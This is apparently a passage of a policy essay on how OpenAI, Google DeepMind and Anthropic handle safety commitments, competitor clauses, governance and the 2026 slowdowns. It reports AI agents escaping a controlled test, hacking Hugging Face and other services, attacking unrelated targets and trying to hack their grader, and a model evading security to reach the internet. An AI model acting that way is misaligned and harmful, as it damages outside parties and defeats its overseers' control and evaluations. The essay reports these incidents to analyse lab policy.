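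Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic, which he heads, has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. But holding back a product is different from spending a lead on alignment. While Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, its own researchers could go on using the model, and its rivals could not learn from it by studying its output. A lab that sells nothing for six months but keeps training better systems may end up further ahead.

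### What the labs may do if rivals are careless

The safety policies of all three labs have a competitor-contingent clause, which lets the lab relax a safeguard if rivals do not keep a comparable one. OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contain the other two.

| Lab | What rivals do | What follows |
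|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if it confirms that the risks have changed, announces the adjustment, judges that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stays "more protective" |
| Google DeepMind | Similarly capable public models have few safeguards against misuse | Google DeepMind may conclude that releasing its own model adds little risk |
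| Anthropic | No competitor will soon have a comparably advanced model | Anthropic will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Anthropic | Every competitor at that level has strong safety measures | Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay until it can |

Google DeepMind's rules mostly govern release. For dangers such as help with biological weapons, the company must have adequate safeguards before it offers a model to the public, but not before it uses the model internally or develops it further. It does need adequate security for the model's code and data at those earlier stages, but it may accept security that only matches what other labs apply to similar models.

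OpenAI's clause may soon change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause, the foundation of its approach to severe risks. By August it was rewriting the framework because its models were nearing the highest danger levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic's policy used to be much stricter. In 2023, the company promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable, and it repeated the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). A footnote in the 2024 version let it lower its requirements if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic made this exception central to the policy. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from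 what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic has come closer than any other lab to promising to spend a lead. It says it will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" if two conditions hold. The first is that Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a model that could replace all its researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of AI progress. The second is that Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, which it admits it will often lack.

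Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead and needs twenty-four months to align its system. Under its policy, it would stop and work on alignment while its rivals caught up, and could then restart with at least fifteen months of alignment work left. It could restart even earlier, while still two or three months ahead, because the policy doesn't define a "significant" lead in months. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances, and it now says it would "strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to whoever is running the company.

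### Why stop alone, and who goes first?

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly argued that one lab's security protections are worth much less to society if others do not adopt them.

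This is a good argument against stopping permanently while others continue, but a weaker one against a lab spending a lead it already has on alignment, because for a few months nobody less careful takes over. Anthropic draws this distinction in its own policy. The argument also relies on each lab's opinion of itself, which Karnofsky warned may be biased.

Critics object that every lab can use its rivals as an excuse to be less careful. Google DeepMind can point to a poorly guarded public model when it releases its own. OpenAI can then argue that the risks have changed, and Anthropic can conclude that its competitors are too close for it to wait. All three would be less careful than before without having broken their policies. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective limits how far it can follow a careless rival, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has kept that promise.

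When OpenAI introduced its clause, Fortune (2025) cited critics including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. After Anthropic's rewrite, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. He asked why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic could not.

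Anthropic's conditional promise to match careful rivals could still help sustain a shared slowdown like the one in Fudenberg and Koh's model, provided the labs can see what the others are doing. But the conditions in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's promises mainly allow those labs to do less.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

In 2023, leading AI companies also made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models before release and to protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies against a detailed rubric, based on their public disclosures.

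Scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, and the sixteen companies averaged a little over half. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic and Google, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where eleven of them scored zero. Theft could erase a lab's lead, although a company may have good security that it doesn't describe in public.

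Many of the commitments were vaguely worded, and the White House set up no way to check whether companies kept them. None of the eight involved slowing down. OpenAI's 83% therefore shows that the company often does what it says about testing and disclosure, but is little evidence of whether it would give up a lead.

The commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, that would define the level of risk they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

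The firms kept their promise to publish safety policies better than they kept their other promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve companies with published policies, all of them signatories of the Seoul commitments. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft ready for the deadline, then missed its own date for the final version and published it that August. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing the model's safety report. No signatory has announced that it stopped developing a model because the risk had become intolerable, so the most important promise, to stop in that situation, remains untested.

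Labs find it easier to keep promises that help them build better safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an automated system that could find ways around the company's protections against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as hundreds of outside testers. Meeting this goal didn't require the company to stop training a model. It finished in October, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

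### Boards and trustees

A promise is more credible if someone without a stake in the race can enforce it. OpenAI's founders gave that job to a nonprofit board, which controlled the company and owed its first duty to humanity. In November 2023, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The episode showed that the board could not use its strongest power, firing the chief executive, against the wishes of staff and investors. But the board had not accused Altman of releasing an unsafe model, so the episode is weak evidence of how it would have handled one.

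Since the 2025 restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit has controlled a for-profit company that is legally allowed to weigh the public good against profit. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release. But nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the restructuring. Christiano is one of the two who do not. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks, which OpenAI denies.

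Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure so that a single corporation would not control an AGI they might build. Google ended the talks in 2021. In 2023, as ChatGPT gained users, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. After the merger, DeepMind would need Google's consent to close off part of itself as Yudkowsky had suggested. Google DeepMind's safety framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

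Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. The trustees can demand an outside review of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. If Anthropic wants to go ahead mainly because other labs' systems are already dangerous, both the board and the Trust must approve the report that makes that case. This approval is required when the temptation to race would be strongest.

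They have less control over the rules. The board only has to consult the Trust before changing the safety policy, and the Trust did not prevent the February 2026 rewrite. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic went public in November 2026. As a public benefit corporation, it can legally put safety ahead of profit, but a long delay could now lower the share price and reduce the savings of the employees who would have to carry it out.

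## The calls to slow down in autumn 2026, what followed, and how they are judged

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke out of a controlled test. They hacked Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services that OpenAI did not name. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that the agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. They hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He thought a more capable group with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe.

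OpenAI slowed down, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the break-in, and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. For two weeks OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. TechSpot reported that it also suspended research in which frontier models could run code or go online, and restarted some of it under tighter controls. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

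Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks. But OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, only about four weeks after Axios reported the delay. Semafor thought the slowdown made good business sense, because OpenAI would not last long selling unreliable products. On that reading, the pause is another case of a visible failure forcing a lab to act, as Christiano expected.

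Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had shared safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted him as saying that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he thought that broader intervention was also necessary. Willison (2026) picked out his strongest argument for continuing quickly, that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI. Pachocki warned against using this as an excuse for recklessness.

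On the same day, OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's research was speeding up when the man running it called for a slowdown.

Two days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote.

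### Amodei's plan and its limit

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. In 2023, he had thought a slowdown made little sense because models were still too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and because he thought every lab should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. He now believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

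He called for pacing, which means slowing capability gains, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. His plan has three steps.

| Step | Who has to act | Progress by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators check each lab's safety practices and report incidents | Each lab, by itself | Anthropic had begun working with evaluators, and OpenAI had promised to follow |
| Labs in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | The labs, with government help | Labs had made proposals but had not agreed on a limit |
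| Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments | Governments, chiefly those of the United States and China | The White House had taken steps towards an incident hotline with China |

Only the first step applied to Anthropic alone. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They can check whether a lab is slowing down, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model would help sustain a shared slowdown, but their presence does not itself slow a lab down.

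In the second step, Amodei wrote, democracies could slow down only by as much as their labs led China's, or Chinese projects would pull ahead and endanger national security. In November he estimated that this lead was rarely more than six to twelve months. It would cover the extra year or two he wanted for alignment only if the lead were a full twelve months and one extra year were enough. To get more time, democracies would have to persuade China to slow down too, or widen their lead with measures such as export controls on chips. Aschenbrenner made a similar case for a wide lead in 2024.

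Amodei thought the easiest agreement to reach with China would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thought joint testing before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He argued that each side would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast."

Within nine hours, his main rivals had endorsed the general idea. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed to be paced. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of the three had agreed to a particular delay.

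### China, capture and competition law

Washington's objections were about China and the labs' motives. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said a few days earlier that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". This is a serious objection to a long halt by one country, but a weaker one to Amodei's proposal, which would end the slowdown before China caught up. Officials may not trust anyone's estimate of when China would catch up, however.

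David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their calls were a bid for regulatory capture (rules that protect the companies asking for them) or "an election-season psyop". Anthropic announced its own delay eleven weeks later, after the midterm elections, which counts against the election motive. The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss, because a leading lab may profit from rules that stop others from catching up. But the law Amodei later proposed would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would burden Anthropic but not small competitors.

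Competition law is another obstacle. Companies that agree to hold back their products may be breaking it, and Amodei accepted that some forms of coordination would need government support. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement.

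Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. The antitrust problem arises from agreements between competitors, and a lab that delays its own model for its own reasons has made no such agreement. Antitrust law may therefore explain why the labs have no joint slowdown, but it is a poor excuse for a leading lab that won't use its lead to work on alignment.

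### Anthropic's six weeks

On 5 November, METR published an assessment based partly on Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. Anthropic soon said that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating its work.

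At the end of the month, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next generation of models. Anthropic moved the start from November to January and may delay it further. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that the company will use the time mainly to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

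Only the second of these purposes strictly counts as spending a lead on alignment. Better security mainly protects the lead, though Christiano also wanted it in place before labs went any faster.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety researchers can use it during the wait. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). If Anthropic trained such a model every three months, the 14-day wait would take up about 15% of each cycle, and the legal wait between two-thirds and nearly all of it. Older models could still be used for capability research during either wait.

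Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models among the new measures, and reports that Amodei called the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Separately, Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its controls. Limiting internal use is a bigger sacrifice than holding back a product, because a lab normally uses its newest model to build the next one.

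Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A full six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over OpenAI and Google, or all of a six-week lead. Amodei did not say how far ahead Anthropic was, and the general gap between labs doesn't measure Anthropic's lead over either company.

The delay looks smaller when compared with how fast progress is. If Anthropic advances twice as fast as it used to but makes no progress for six weeks, it would still advance as much in a year as it once did in 92 weeks, compared with 104 without the break. Six weeks is also far less than the year or two Amodei thought would make a large difference, and MIRI would expect alignment to need even longer.

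Anthropic may lose less than six weeks, because it can continue other kinds of training. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a sham. The embedded evaluators should be able to answer the question, if Anthropic lets them publish what they find.

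Anthropic's safety policy did not clearly require the delay. METR's estimate suggests that the company meets the policy's first condition for spending a lead, but it can hardly meet the second, which concerns competitors, when its rivals are within a few months of it. Anthropic therefore seems to have done somewhat more than it promised.

Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading doesn't establish how shareholders would react to a year-long delay, but it is some evidence that a newly public company can delay briefly without its share price falling.

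### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind did

OpenAI had paused again in September. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the company delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around its security and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI said this pause came "at a real competitive cost". Altman had already endorsed pacing, but the incident forced the decision. Anthropic acted without such an incident, which is closer to what a leading lab would have to do if alignment problems stayed hidden until too late.

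On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they presented limits as compatible with continuing to build smarter AI. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) pointed out that they named no first limit, no one to check compliance and no penalty for violations.

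Google DeepMind has announced no comparable delay, and Hassabis's endorsement has so far been compatible with going faster. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, a day before Amodei's second essay, the company credited self-improvement for the leap in its Gemini models.

### The race to the top

Amodei defends Anthropic's place at the frontier with what he calls the race to the top, in which a successful lab with good safety practices puts pressure on others to copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few such messages. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

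Amodei says that the strategy works better if Anthropic leads, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave illustrative numbers for a lab in Anthropic's position, with an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic reaches AGI first and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic is as likely as not to be first, the chance of a good outcome is 70% if it stays in the race and 60% if it leaves. But those figures don't account for Amodei's own admission. If Anthropic's presence makes everyone move faster, and the haste lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than ten percentage points, Anthropic does more good by leaving, though nobody has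 measured either effect.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argued that Anthropic encourages others both to adopt its safety practices and to race to superintelligence. He considers those practices badly inadequate, so he thinks their spread does not make up for the racing. He also noted that, by Amodei's account, a lab can still lead by example from second place. This is a good reply to the claim that Anthropic must stay in front, since a lab that spends its lead on alignment would keep much of its influence.

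Other critics doubt Anthropic's sincerity. When the company floated a global slowdown in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The November delay weakens that charge without disproving it. Anthropic also held back the first Claude in 2022, but it has never waited long enough to show what it would do if waiting meant losing its place at the frontier.

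### Testimony from inside the labs

Jan Leike wrote when he left OpenAI in 2024 that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, later lead author of *AI 2027*, left the same year because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares.

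Kokotajlo was willing to give up money to speak freely, so his sincerity is hard to doubt. But people who resign in protest are likely to be the most worried, and they may judge those who stay too harshly. Leike's evidence is the most specific, because he ran the team that was short of computing power. He then joined Anthropic, which suggests he thought some labs took the problem more seriously than others.

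Coxon's resignation complicates that comparison, since he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Senior employees rarely say this about their own company, and he had little to gain by exaggerating. Coxon and Hubinger disagree about how willing Anthropic is to be careful, but they agree that its efforts so far are not enough.

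Google DeepMind's founders have spoken about the last stage before AGI for much longer. In DeepMind's own podcast in 2022, Hassabis said that as AGI came close, it might be best to stop improving the systems' performance and analyse them in minute detail, with help from the world's best scientists. At Davos in January 2026, he said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. That condition matters because a lab with a comfortable lead could have carried out the 2022 idea alone, but by 2026 DeepMind had several close rivals.

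His co-founder Shane Legg has said more about the danger than about slowing down. In a 2011 interview, he named AI as his number one risk for the century. In 2023, he and Hassabis both signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Long-held fears are better evidence than ones that appear just before an election, but Legg helped build one of the leading labs despite his.

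A lab's lobbying can reveal more than its leaders' warnings, because lobbying affects rules the lab would have to obey. The New York legislator Alex Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. If he is right, OpenAI has opposed a legal requirement for the kind of inspection that Altman welcomed as a voluntary measure.

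### Pause advocates and the public

On the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Coxon spoke to them. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab.

Many pause advocates argue that good intentions cannot stop the race. They say that any lab that stops alone loses customers, staff and influence to the others, so its leaders will always find a reason to continue, and that only rules that bind everyone can change this. The labs partly agree. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quoted Anthropic as saying that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in several countries. The labs' safety policies also contain clauses that depend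 on what competitors do, which follow the same reasoning.

The events of 2026 fit most of this argument. Two labs slowed down for weeks though no law required it, so not every delay needs outside rules. But neither lab stopped, and both asked for rules that would cover their rivals. The advocates and Amodei disagree most about what such rules should do. The advocates want them to forbid dangerous work, while Amodei wants them to give safety researchers time to keep up with it.

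In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, conducted in August 2024 and published in April 2025, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In a separate survey of 1,013 AI experts, 55% gave the same answer.

The question was about American companies in general, and most respondents had no inside knowledge of a frontier lab, so their answers cannot show whether Anthropic would wait another six weeks in January. Distrust can still affect the outcome by making voters more willing to support compulsory rules, which would leave less of the choice to the labs.
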